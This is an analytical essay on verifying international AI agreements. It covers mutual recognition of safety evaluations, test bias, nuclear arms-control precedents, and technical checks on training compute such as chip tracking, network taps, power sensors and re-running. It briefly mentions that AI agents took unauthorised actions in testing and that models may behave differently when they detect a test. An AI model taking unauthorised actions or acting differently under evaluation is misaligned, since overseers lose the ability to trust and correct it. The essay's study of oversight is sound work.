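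They missed that deadline by well over a decade. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to judge a separate inspectorate in each EU country, and comparing laws and procedures on paper did not persuade it that they all worked to the same standard. In 2012 Congress gave the FDA clearer powers to rely on foreign inspections. From 2014 its staff watched European inspectorates audit one another, and European officials audited the FDA.

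The FDA then began to rely on European inspectorates country by country, starting with eight in November 2017 and adding the last of the 28 in July 2019. Both sides kept the right to do their own inspections.

Two allies with long experience of regulating medicines needed about two decades to accept each other's inspections, although some of that time went on law and administration. The decisive step was watching the other side's inspectors at work. AI institutes could start by letting a partner's staff sit in on a real evaluation. A government could also accept results from one institute, or on one subject, before it accepts the rest.

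The EU's AI Act already lets assessors from outside the EU certify high-risk AI systems if the EU has an agreement with their country. The rules for those systems have not yet taken effect, so nobody has used the provision.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

States can also stop accepting certificates they have relied on for years. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and other countries' regulators largely accepted its judgement, as they usually did for American aircraft. The plane had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

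China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after its second crash. European regulators followed a day later, while the FAA still maintained that the plane was safe to fly, but the FAA grounded it on March 13. Investigators later found that important FAA officials had not fully understood MCAS, flight-control software that Boeing had made more powerful during development. They also found that the FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, so foreign regulators that accepted the FAA's certification had in effect been relying on the manufacturer.

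After Boeing fixed the design, Europe's regulator did its own review and test flights and set some additional conditions. It cleared the plane in January 2021, two months after the FAA. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. The European regulator kept accepting American certificates for other aircraft but looked more closely at the riskiest parts of new designs.

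A state that accepts a foreign AI certificate could be in the same position. According to Brundage and colleagues, auditors in a first-level audit take the company's statements largely at face value. A government that recognises such an audit is trusting a foreign developer through two intermediaries. The agreement should at least specify which evidence came from the developer and which the auditors produced.

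MCAS also shows why a certificate has to reflect changes to the product. Developers change AI models far more often than Boeing changes an aircraft, sometimes within days of a test. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that automatically become invalid when the model or its safeguards change materially. An agreement between states would need the same rule, and a way to quickly suspend recognition of a single model without ending the whole agreement.

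### Whose tests count

Whether states accept each other's tests also depends on who wrote them. Dong, a researcher at Tsinghua University, argues that American institutions write most of the standards for judging frontier models, and write them for American products. Her example is Mythos, which Anthropic released in April 2026, at first only to selected institutions. She says outsiders can't tell who assessed it, and that access followed political alliances more closely than safety records. In her view, terms such as "frontier threshold" now also serve industrial policy by protecting some companies and making export controls look respectable.

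Some evidence supports this. The network's guidance builds mainly on a NIST document, and its hacking tests used an American version of one set of exercises. In September 2025 the American institute published a comparison in which models from the Chinese company DeepSeek did worse than American ones on performance and security. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used it to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The hacking tests also showed how much the choice of questions affects the result, so if a government sets a pass mark, whoever picks the questions largely decides which models pass.

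But a test by an American body, or by one of its allies, does not necessarily favour American companies. Dong herself mentions that Britain's institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The second joint test found weaknesses in a Google model. Lutnick's use of the DeepSeek results doesn't show that the questions were unfair. To check for bias, Chinese and American experts could each write a test of the same ability and run both on models from both countries. If the models ranked differently depending on which country's experts wrote the test, Dong would have a strong case.

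The Atlantic Council makes a related complaint on behalf of countries that use AI but build little of it. A few countries develop the influential models and the methods for testing them, and those methods may miss how a model behaves in other languages and societies.

The joint tests partly support this. In the first, only the American team tested languages other than English, and it gave the model worked examples only in English. The model did far worse in Yoruba and Swahili. In the second, which covered ten languages, Vij and colleagues found that safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, though within about 10 to 15% of the English results. The safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking, and for at least one model only about half of the answers in Japanese, Korean and Swahili were acceptable.

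On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, and in the third exercise, Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern across languages. There is stronger evidence that automated graders are unreliable outside English. In the second test, the grader's judgments differed from people's on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu, a language of southern India. A Japanese regulator would learn rather little about how a model treats Japanese users from a certificate based on automated tests in English.

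Translation alone doesn't solve the problem. Canadian graders found that a prompt about misusing a T. S. Eliot poem no longer tested anything under Canadian law, because his copyright expired there in 2016. The second and third exercises also left out Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese and Russian, and tested Mandarin without a Chinese institute taking part.

### Tests that both sides write and can repeat

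To resolve the dispute, Dong proposes jointly designed tests that third parties can repeat. The network has already done some of this among friendly states. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, and Japan supplied questions about privacy. When the mathematics scores differed in the first test, any of the three teams could look for the error because they all had the code. A country that suspects bias could look for it in the same way.

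To make a test repeatable, the partners would have to agree on the questions, the scoring rules, the number of attempts and how to treat borderline answers before anyone sees a result. Each country could write some of the questions in its own language, with its own laws in mind.

A test that anyone can repeat is also one that developers can train for. Models that have seen the questions score higher than they should, so NAAIMES suggests keeping questions or answers private. For dangerous subjects, Canada's institute recommends publishing the purpose and method of a test but withholding hazardous material, according to UK AISI. Rivals could each write half the questions, exchange them only on the day of the test and publish them afterwards. That would work for tests on false statements or fraud, but not on biological weapons, because the questions themselves would reveal too much.

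Joint design also does not settle how much risk is acceptable. Dong expects governments to keep arguing about where to draw red lines. They could still agree on how to measure a model and each apply their own limits, much as countries measure drivers' blood alcohol the same way but set different legal limits.

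## Deciding when checks can stand in for trust

States need less trust to make an agreement when they are more likely to catch cheating early. But rivals first have to agree to the checks, and researchers disagree about whether they will do so without some existing trust. Most of the evidence comes from nuclear arms control, where American and Soviet inspectors spent years visiting each other's missile sites.

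### Which comes first

Dong argues that states should start joint work on AI checks while trust is still scarce, rather than rebuild trust first. In her view, Washington and Moscow did not wait for trust during the Cold War, but used seismometers, satellites and inspectors so that neither had to rely on the other's goodwill. Egel and Vaynman (2021) read the history similarly in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*. They argue that a state must believe the other side sees benefits in an agreement, but need not believe that the other side will comply.

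Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that the major powers need a minimum of trust before they will agree to verify each other's AI development. Xiao also writes of "a minimum level of mutual confidence", but as a requirement for official talks rather than for inspections. Barnett's minimum may be quite low, since he cites as a precedent the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, under which Washington and Moscow accepted invasive monitoring despite deep mutual distrust.

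These views are compatible as far as they concern different beliefs. Dong writes about the inspecting state, which doubts that its partner will comply and can use checks to make up for some of the missing trust. Barnett worries about the inspected state, which may refuse to open sensitive sites to a rival. The inspected state cannot learn from checks on its own sites what the rival will do with the information.

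Dong and Xiao disagree about what officials should do while relations are bad. Dong advises building the tools anyway, while Xiao asks for a pause in new sanctions before talks, which implies that good tools will not be enough. Dong is right about research, which can go ahead before either government accepts inspections, but installing the tools in a rival's data centres has to wait until the rival accepts them.

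### How much a state can afford to reveal

An honest state can have good reason to keep inspectors out. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspectors who can spot a violation can usually spot military weaknesses too. The paper uses this to explain why states seldom agree to limit their arms, even though limits would save both sides money. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why they don't, because a state could prove its compliance by opening its territory.

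In the model, one state might arm and the other might monitor it. In each round, the monitoring state either offers a settlement of their disputes or takes a costly step, such as attacking or building up its own forces. The other state decides whether to admit monitors and whether to work secretly on a new weapon. If the work succeeds, the weapon becomes public and its owner can demand a better settlement. Spies and satellites give the monitoring state some chance of noticing the work before it succeeds. Inspectors raise that chance, but what they learn may also help the monitoring state in a war.

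An agreement therefore has to meet two conditions. The transparency requirement is that the chance of detection must be high enough that secret work is not worth the risk. The security requirement is that monitors must not learn so much that their government would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement.

The first condition depends on how fast a state could build the weapon. Suppose the state values having the weapon 50 points more than being caught and punished, loses 1 point for each round of secret work, and gets a reward of 20 points for keeping the agreement. If the work has a 10% chance of succeeding in any round, the state expects to gain 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4 points by trying. It loses the reward if the work succeeds or if monitors catch it first, so an 11% chance of detection cancels the gain. If the chance of success is 30%, the expected gain is 14 points, and monitors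 need a 57% chance of detecting the work to cancel it. A laboratory that could reach a dangerous ability within weeks therefore needs much closer monitoring than a shipyard that takes years to build a battleship.

If spies and satellites can provide the required transparency on their own, states can agree on limits without inspections. Otherwise, they need a level of access that reveals enough to satisfy the inspecting state while remaining safe enough for the state being inspected, and sometimes no such level exists.

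Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the other state would detect cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without an agreement. That may not be true for AI, because a government that had let its AI programme run down under a treaty would respond more slowly than one that had never signed.

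### Three arms races

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to fear for the regime's survival. The United States was helping Saddam Hussein's opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors needed to see the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. They needed to question the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind.

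Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as proof that it had something to hide. A government that refuses AI inspectors may be cheating, or it may be protecting something else at the site. A neutral inspectorate would not necessarily have helped in Iraq, because the inspectors there already worked for a United Nations commission. Coe and Vaynman go further and conclude that, without this trade-off, inspections would have prevented the 2003 war. Their conclusion assumes that the US government cared more about disarming Iraq than about removing Saddam.

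Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their largest warships without any inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could count them. Limits on armies and air forces were harder, since a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. France insisted on inspections. Britain refused because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it. Even friendly states can therefore have secrets that an inspection would expose. The powers limited the weapons that were easiest to count, while competition in aircraft and ground forces continued.

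The Cold War case shows that the trade-off can ease. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere" to enforce limits on intermediate-range missiles, which Soviet crews could move by night on mobile launchers. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and industrial processes. From 1986 Washington proposed much narrower access. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals were hiding waste and incompetence more than military strength. The two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. Better inspection design and Moscow's political decision that secrecy mattered less than the army said both made the agreement possible.

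The arms races in these three settings account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases for their variety, so the cases show that the problem is common but not how often it was decisive.

### Where AI falls

To find out which technologies make the problem worst, Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, rated 24 kinds of weapons technology on two scales. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civil uses, judging by the object's physical features, how its makers develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they could convert it. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. The more widely a country uses a technology, the more an inspector can learn about things the agreement does not cover.

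| | Few uses | Woven into many activities |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since about 1970: hardly any agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right cell a "dead zone". The one arms control agreement they found there, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could create "an unacceptable risk" by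 disclosing information.

Civilian and military uses of nuclear material are just as hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. States accepted inspectors anyway because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

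AI does badly on both scales. Civil and military systems can use identical chips and model weights, developers usually train a general model before adapting it, and both kinds of user can share a data centre. Converting a model from civil to military use may take only new instructions. AI is also spreading through offices, factories and armed forces, so an inspector who learned how a leading model works might learn something about all three. For these reasons, Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control military AI will fail.

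Their prediction goes beyond their data, which cover weapons and the vehicles that carry them but not technologies that only improve other weapons, as much military AI does. AI's position also depends on what the agreement limits. The treaty plan that Barnett analyses would ban every training run above a set size, whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to tell civil from military projects. Coe and Vaynman mention that the powers of the 1930s could similarly have banned all motor vehicles, civil and military, and checked the ban without inspectors, but at enormous cost to the economy. A ban on very large training runs would cost less because existing models would stay in use, but any benefits from larger models would be lost.

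Such a ban would not make AI less widely used, and inspectors could still see other secrets at the same site. Governments could reduce this risk by confining large training runs to separate data centres. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour, such as attacks on power grids, instead of the technology. Other states can observe the effects of an attack without inspecting anyone's computers, but only after the damage is done.

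### What nuclear inspectors could see

The negotiators of the INF Treaty and New START, a 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, limited what inspectors could learn. The figures come from the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) and the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

| | INF Treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers on each side |
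| Short-notice inspections each side could make | 20 a year at first, later 15, then 10 | 18 a year |
| What inspectors could see | Declared sites, the destruction of missiles, and the size of missiles leaving one factory | The number of warheads on a missile of their choice |
| What stayed hidden | The inside of that factory | The warheads themselves, under covers, and any in storage |
| Body for disputes | Special Verification Commission | Bilateral Consultative Commission |
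| End of inspections | May 2001, as planned | March 2020, because of Covid-19 |

The hardest problem under the INF Treaty was a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. It had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked much like it from outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes how up to 30 American inspectors could watch the gates day and night but could not enter. They weighed and measured railcars, and eight times a year they could have a missile's canister opened. An X-ray machine, CargoScan, measured the length of the missile's second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. This 20-centimetre difference let the Americans check the treaty without learning how the Soviet Union built its newest missile.

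A Soviet team had the same rights at a former rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah. The team used simpler equipment, measuring vehicles with a striped pole, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). Over 13 years, the United States made 851 inspections of all kinds under the treaty, and the Soviet Union and its successors made 540.

CargoScan also caused the worst dispute. In February 1990 Soviet officials objected to how the Americans would store its tapes, operate it and keep people safe from the X-rays. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* recounts how a missile left the site in March while the two sides disagreed about whether the machine was ready. Delegations flew in from both capitals to settle the matter. Disputes normally went from the factory to the governments and then to the Special Verification Commission, which met 26 times. The parties amended their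 inspection procedures 16 times without renegotiating the treaty. An AI agreement would need a similar way to update its procedures, because its inspectors' equipment would probably go out of date faster than an X-ray machine.

### How New START outlived its inspections

New START began well. Each side used all 18 of its inspections in the first year, and together they exchanged 1,800 notices about their forces, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New START* reported. Both sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission last met in October 2021, and in August 2022 Russia stopped cooperating with inspections to protest American support for Ukraine, according to Defense News' *US accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms control treaty* (2023). Russia also complained that its inspectors no longer had equal access to American sites.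 The United States replied that American sanctions did not keep them out.

The commission existed to settle such disputes. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*, it planned to meet in Cairo in late November 2022, but Russia called the meeting off a day before. The treaty required a meeting within 45 days of the requested date, but nothing could make Russia attend. In January 2023 the State Department said it could not certify Russian compliance, and in February Russia suspended the treaty. Russia later offered to keep to the main limits for a year after the treaty ended. The United States had not replied when New START expired on February 5, 2026, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026).

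The treaty therefore ran for almost six years without inspections. They stopped because of a virus, not because inspectors had found a hidden missile, and a war then kept them from resuming, so better detection equipment would not have helped. An AI agreement could at least specify which remote checks continue when visits stop, and how long a state must keep complying without visits.

### Whether inspections produced trust

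Inspections produced some trust between the people involved. The Federation of American Scientists records that a Soviet inspection chief, Colonel Shabalin, spoke of good working relations within months of the first visits. In The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, George Connell, one of the first American commanders at Votkinsk, still spoke of his respect for the Soviet officers long afterwards. Admitting inspectors was also a costly signal, which American negotiators took as evidence that Gorbachev's reforms were real, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START*. But New START's inspectors had more than 30 years of joint experience by 2022, and this did not keep the inspections going.

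There is better evidence that checks replaced one kind of trust, the belief that the other side will comply. When the Soviet Union negotiated the INF Treaty, it was already violating a 1972 treaty on missile defence with a radar at Krasnoyarsk, and it did not deal with the violation until 1989. Egel and Vaynman use this case to argue that past cheating need not prevent a new agreement. The United States had little reason to trust the Soviets to comply, so it relied on inspections. By May 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

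Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, draws the opposite lesson. He quotes the strategist Colin Gray's view that arms control works best when it is needed least, and argues that Russia and China want to overturn the order that the United States wants to preserve. No inspection can reconcile those aims. He notes that the first Trump administration left the INF Treaty because Russia had violated it. The destroyed missiles are evidence against his claim that agreements between adversaries must fail, but the later history supports a weaker version of it. The INF ban had no end date, but its inspections stopped in 2001, and the violation that ended the treaty came later. It is unknown whether inspectors would have caught the violation, since they could visit only certain sites.

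Checks depended on political conditions throughout. Soviet leaders had to accept less secrecy, and inspections under New START ended once Moscow no longer wanted to host them. Dong is therefore right that rivals can start without believing each other's promises. Barnett is also right that a minimum of trust is necessary, but it seems to consist of two narrower beliefs: that the other side still wants the agreement, and that its inspectors will not do serious harm. A government planning AI inspections should look for evidence of both, before and after it signs.

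### Why AI is harder to inspect than missiles

Dong herself warns that the nuclear record offers limited guidance. AI models are opaque, developers update them quickly, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. The X-ray at Votkinsk measured a missile's length without changing it, but a test of whether a model would deceive its users can change the tendency it is meant to measure.

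This problem mainly affects agreements about how models behave. Inspectors do not need to understand a model to measure how much computing power its developer used, so a limit on training is closer to the nuclear treaties. To deal with rapid change, Dong proposes continuous checking, as at Votkinsk, instead of a single certificate.

But rapid change also weakens limits on training. A ceiling of 1,550 warheads meant much the same in 2026 as in 2011. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, a training run of the same length would take about 11,000 chips after two years at the slow rate and about 28 at the fast one. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit and searching smaller sites, which would expose more secrets each time.

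The largest difference between missiles and AI models is that inspectors could watch a missile being destroyed. Ordinary AI training leaves many copies of a model on different machines, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A model that needed tens of thousands of chips to train may run on a few, in a building that satellites would not identify. Checks can therefore replace more trust before anyone has trained a dangerous model than afterwards, when each government would largely have to trust the other not to be using a hidden copy.

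## Checking whether a state keeps an AI agreement

Suppose two rival governments agree that no developer may take a training run past 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications) until the model has passed an agreed safety test. The EU's AI Act uses the same number to decide which general-purpose models it presumes to pose a systemic risk. Four proposed treaties set their limits between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

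Each government would declare its large data centres, the AI chips in them and the jobs those chips ran. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work of checking such a declaration into four parts:

| What inspectors confirm | The breach they are looking for |
|---|---|
| Declared jobs ran as described | A developer reports a training run as smaller than it was |
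| Declared jobs obeyed the rule | A developer admits passing the limit but skipped the test |
| Declared chips did nothing else of that size | A data centre trains a second model in secret |
| No large group of chips is missing from the declaration | A state trains a model at a hidden site |

A state that wants to cheat will choose the kind of breach that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would detect 95% of breaches at declared sites but only 20% at hidden ones, the state will use a hidden site, so the agreement's real detection rate is 20%.

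Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks. Each could in principle cover all four parts by itself, but several depend on unfinished technology. Inspections support most of the layers.

| Layer | What inspectors learn from | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Records that chips sign about their own jobs | Few, unless someone breaks the security | Needs research |
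| Network taps | Data passing between chips or out of a cluster | Few, if only digital fingerprints leave the site | Designs exist |
| Sensors and re-running | Power use, and repeats of parts of declared jobs | Few from sensors; weights, code and data from re-running | Sensors tested on single chips; trusted computers still to build |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who come forward | Anything staff know, unless rules limit the subjects | Could start soon |
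| Interviews | Staff who answer questions | Answers that stray from the agreed subject | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages, hacking | Whatever the agency can find | In use |

### Declaring and inspecting sites

A list of who owns which chips, and where the chips are, is fairly safe to share. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly told each other where their nuclear bases were. A full account of what the chips did is much more sensitive, because checking it can require a model's weights, training data and code. Baker and colleagues therefore want developers to submit the account through technology that runs the checks without showing inspectors the contents.

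*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would make the list easier to check by banning any group of more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Researchers use the H100, a chip from the American company NVIDIA, as a unit for comparing AI hardware. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes inspections under American export licences, and a treaty inspection would work in much the same way. Before the visit, the operator sends a list of serial numbers, a plan of the racks, delivery records and the names of the staff who will guide the inspectors. On site, the inspectors count the chips and compare the serial numbers of a random sample with the list. They should also confirm that the machines work. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men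 linked to the server maker Super Micro over a smuggling scheme that allegedly used non-working replica servers to deceive inspectors.

Inspections need no new technology, and Ansari classes them as usable now. However, they require a lot of staff and let outsiders into sensitive buildings. Inspectors can also confirm that 10,000 chips are present without finding out how they were used last month.

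No inspectorate could be everywhere at once, so many visits would be random. Suppose a country has declared 100 sites, 5 of them are in breach, and inspectors visit 20. The chance that all 5 offenders are among the 80 sites they skip is

80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 = 32%

The inspectors therefore have a 68% chance of visiting at least one offender. If only one site is in breach, the chance is 20%.

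Inspectors who visit an offender may miss the breach. If they recognise it on only half of such visits, their chance of catching at least one of the five offenders falls to 41%. In the earlier example, an untrustworthy state would cheat unless its partner had more than a 50% chance of catching it in time, so these inspections alone would not deter it.

Repeated visits help if the breach continues. If inspectors draw a new random sample of sites every three months, they have a 59% chance of visiting a single offending site within a year and an 83% chance within two. But a training run may take only a month and end between draws. Inspectors could improve their chances by concentrating on the largest sites, as long as they kept some visits random so operators could not predict them.

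### Looking for undeclared sites

Random inspections will miss any data centre that is not on the list of declared sites. Inspectors can look for undeclared sites by searching for the buildings or by tracking the chips, and tracking the chips is more reliable, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Developers are learning to spread one training run over several data centres, so the buildings can be smaller and harder to find, but the chips still come from very few factories. Inspectors would record each chip at the factory and track it through every sale until it is destroyed, perhaps using the location checks that governments are considering for export licences.

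Tracking AI chips works better for new chips than for those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million with no known owner. Inspectors who know a chip's owner may still not know which building it is in. Epoch AI surveyed data centres, looking only for large ones, and located just 15% of the chips.

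People can identify data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size, while smaller sites look much like ordinary commercial buildings. In one test, a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in a set of satellite images and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their figure of 10,000 chips rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

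Whether a missed site matters depends on the limit in the agreement. The times below assume that each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum.

| H100s at the site | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ | Would satellites find it if nobody hid it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years | Probably not |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years | Usually |
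| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days | Yes |

A stricter limit on training compute may prevent more of the dangerous training, but it is harder to enforce. With a limit of 10²⁷ operations, only a very large hidden site could break the rule within a year. With the sample limit of 10²⁵, a site that satellites would probably miss could break it in under ten months. The limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is 10²⁴, which the same site could pass in a month.

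A state that breaks an AI agreement would presumably try to hide the site where it does so. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of an agreement to fail as dangerous training comes to need less computing power. Most treaty proposals focus more on chips that inspectors already know about.

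### Accounting for the chips' time

Inspectors can audit how a declared site uses its chip time. At the speed assumed above, reaching 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours. A site with 20,000 H100s has 14.4 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirm how the operator used 90% of them, about 1.4 million remain unexplained, far fewer than the 7 million needed for a breach.

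After five months, though, the unexplained hours would add up to 7.2 million, enough to pass the limit. Inspectors would therefore have to keep a running total of unexplained hours across all sites that could share a training run. To explain 90% of the hours, they would need at least one of the three technical layers.

### Security features in the chips

The first of these layers uses the AI chips themselves. One feature, secure boot, allows a chip to start only with approved software, which could then sign a record of every job. Another, confidential computing, lets a program work on data that neither the chip's owner nor the program's author can read. One government could use it to run a safety test on another country's model and see only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests of this kind with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

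Signed records would give inspectors the most direct view of what a chip did. But inspectors would have to trust hardware that the other side holds and may have designed. Researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of leading chip makers' products. Manufacturers can rarely repair hardware flaws in finished chips, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

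Ansari judged in April 2026 that confidential computing was better suited to tasks on a single chip than to training runs across thousands. However, the chips may not need to be tamper-proof. Altering thousands of chips one by one is impractical even for a powerful state, so Ansari proposes designs on which tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find. This would not help against a flaw added to the design before the chips were made.

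### Devices that record network traffic

Inspectors who distrust the chips can attach their own devices, such as network taps. Chips constantly exchange data during training, and a tap records some of it so that inspectors can compare it with the declared job. Taps between individual chips would show the most, but manufacturers would have to redesign the networking hardware. Taps further from the chips are easier to install but show less.

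Both sides also have to trust the tap. The operator may fear that it steals secrets, while the inspectors may fear that the operator has altered it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a design that avoids the need for any processor that both sides trust. It works as follows:

1. The device sits on every cable between the cluster and the outside world, and computes a hash of all the data that passes. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data.
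2. Only the hashes go to the inspectors. The operator keeps the data.
3. On that outgoing line, a passive optical splitter divides the light beam and gives the operator an identical copy. The operator can then confirm that nothing except correct hashes has left.
4. Inspectors later choose some hashes at random and ask for the matching data, which the operator sends to a secure facility. Computers there confirm that the data fits both the hash and the declared job.

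The device also rewrites the technical labels on each message and evens out the timing, since either could carry hidden information. The two sides together generate any random numbers it needs, so neither side can choose them.

Inspectors would need to check only a modest sample of records. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much data the cluster has handled. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a little for parts.

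The design relies on guards or cameras to ensure that no other connection leaves the building. It is meant to stop the results of secret work from getting out, but an operator could still train a forbidden model and keep it inside. Taps within the cluster would help address this. The operator must also store all recorded data for as long as the agreement requires.

### Sensors and re-running

Sensors reveal less than taps but are simpler. A chip draws power in a different pattern during training than during inference, when a finished model answers requests. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports measurements from one NVIDIA H200 chip running 17 language models and 25 other programs. A classifier could tell training, inference and other computing apart with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

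In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current that one chip drew during permitted work and had a monitor flag anything different, without teaching it what forbidden training looks like. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

That is a good result for one chip running a small model, but at the same rate, monitors on 100,000 chips would raise more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would therefore have to look for patterns across many chips. The method also depends on a recording of the permitted work. Kimpson found that if this recording is incomplete or the operator has corrupted it, the monitor can miss training without any sign that it is failing. Inspectors can test the monitor with work they know to be training, but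 this does not expose every fault, so they would also need to supervise the recording.

Sensors can show that a chip was training a model, but not that it was training the declared one. To confirm that, inspectors can repeat part of the run. The developer saves snapshots of the model's weights at intervals. Inspectors pick a few of these intervals at random, retrain from the snapshot at the start of each with the declared data and code, and check whether the resulting weights are close to the next snapshot. They can't expect an exact match, because the same computation on AI chips can give slightly different results. They also need further tests to detect faked snapshots.

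Re-running on the inspectors' own computers would expose the developer's most valuable secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a neutral data centre that both sides have examined and can run checks without revealing the data. Baker and colleagues describe how two rivals could share control of such a centre, with the inspecting side providing and securing the machines and the developer's side controlling what information leaves. The centre could also run the safety test on the snapshot from just before the limit, so inspectors would know the developer had not submitted a safer model instead.

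### Staff and spies

Building a frontier model has usually taken hundreds of people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for an early version of Gemini. A state that cheats on an agreement has to keep that many people quiet or build its model with far fewer.

In a whistleblower programme, staff could confidentially read parts of what their employer had declared and tell inspectors if it was false. Baker and colleagues recommend regular in-person meetings, so that a government cannot easily block reports. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests copying the American financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. This might matter more than money to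 an engineer who would otherwise go to prison.

Interviews can help reveal violations because it is hard for many people to keep a false story consistent. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. An agreed list of questions would protect unrelated secrets, but it might also help staff prepare their answers.

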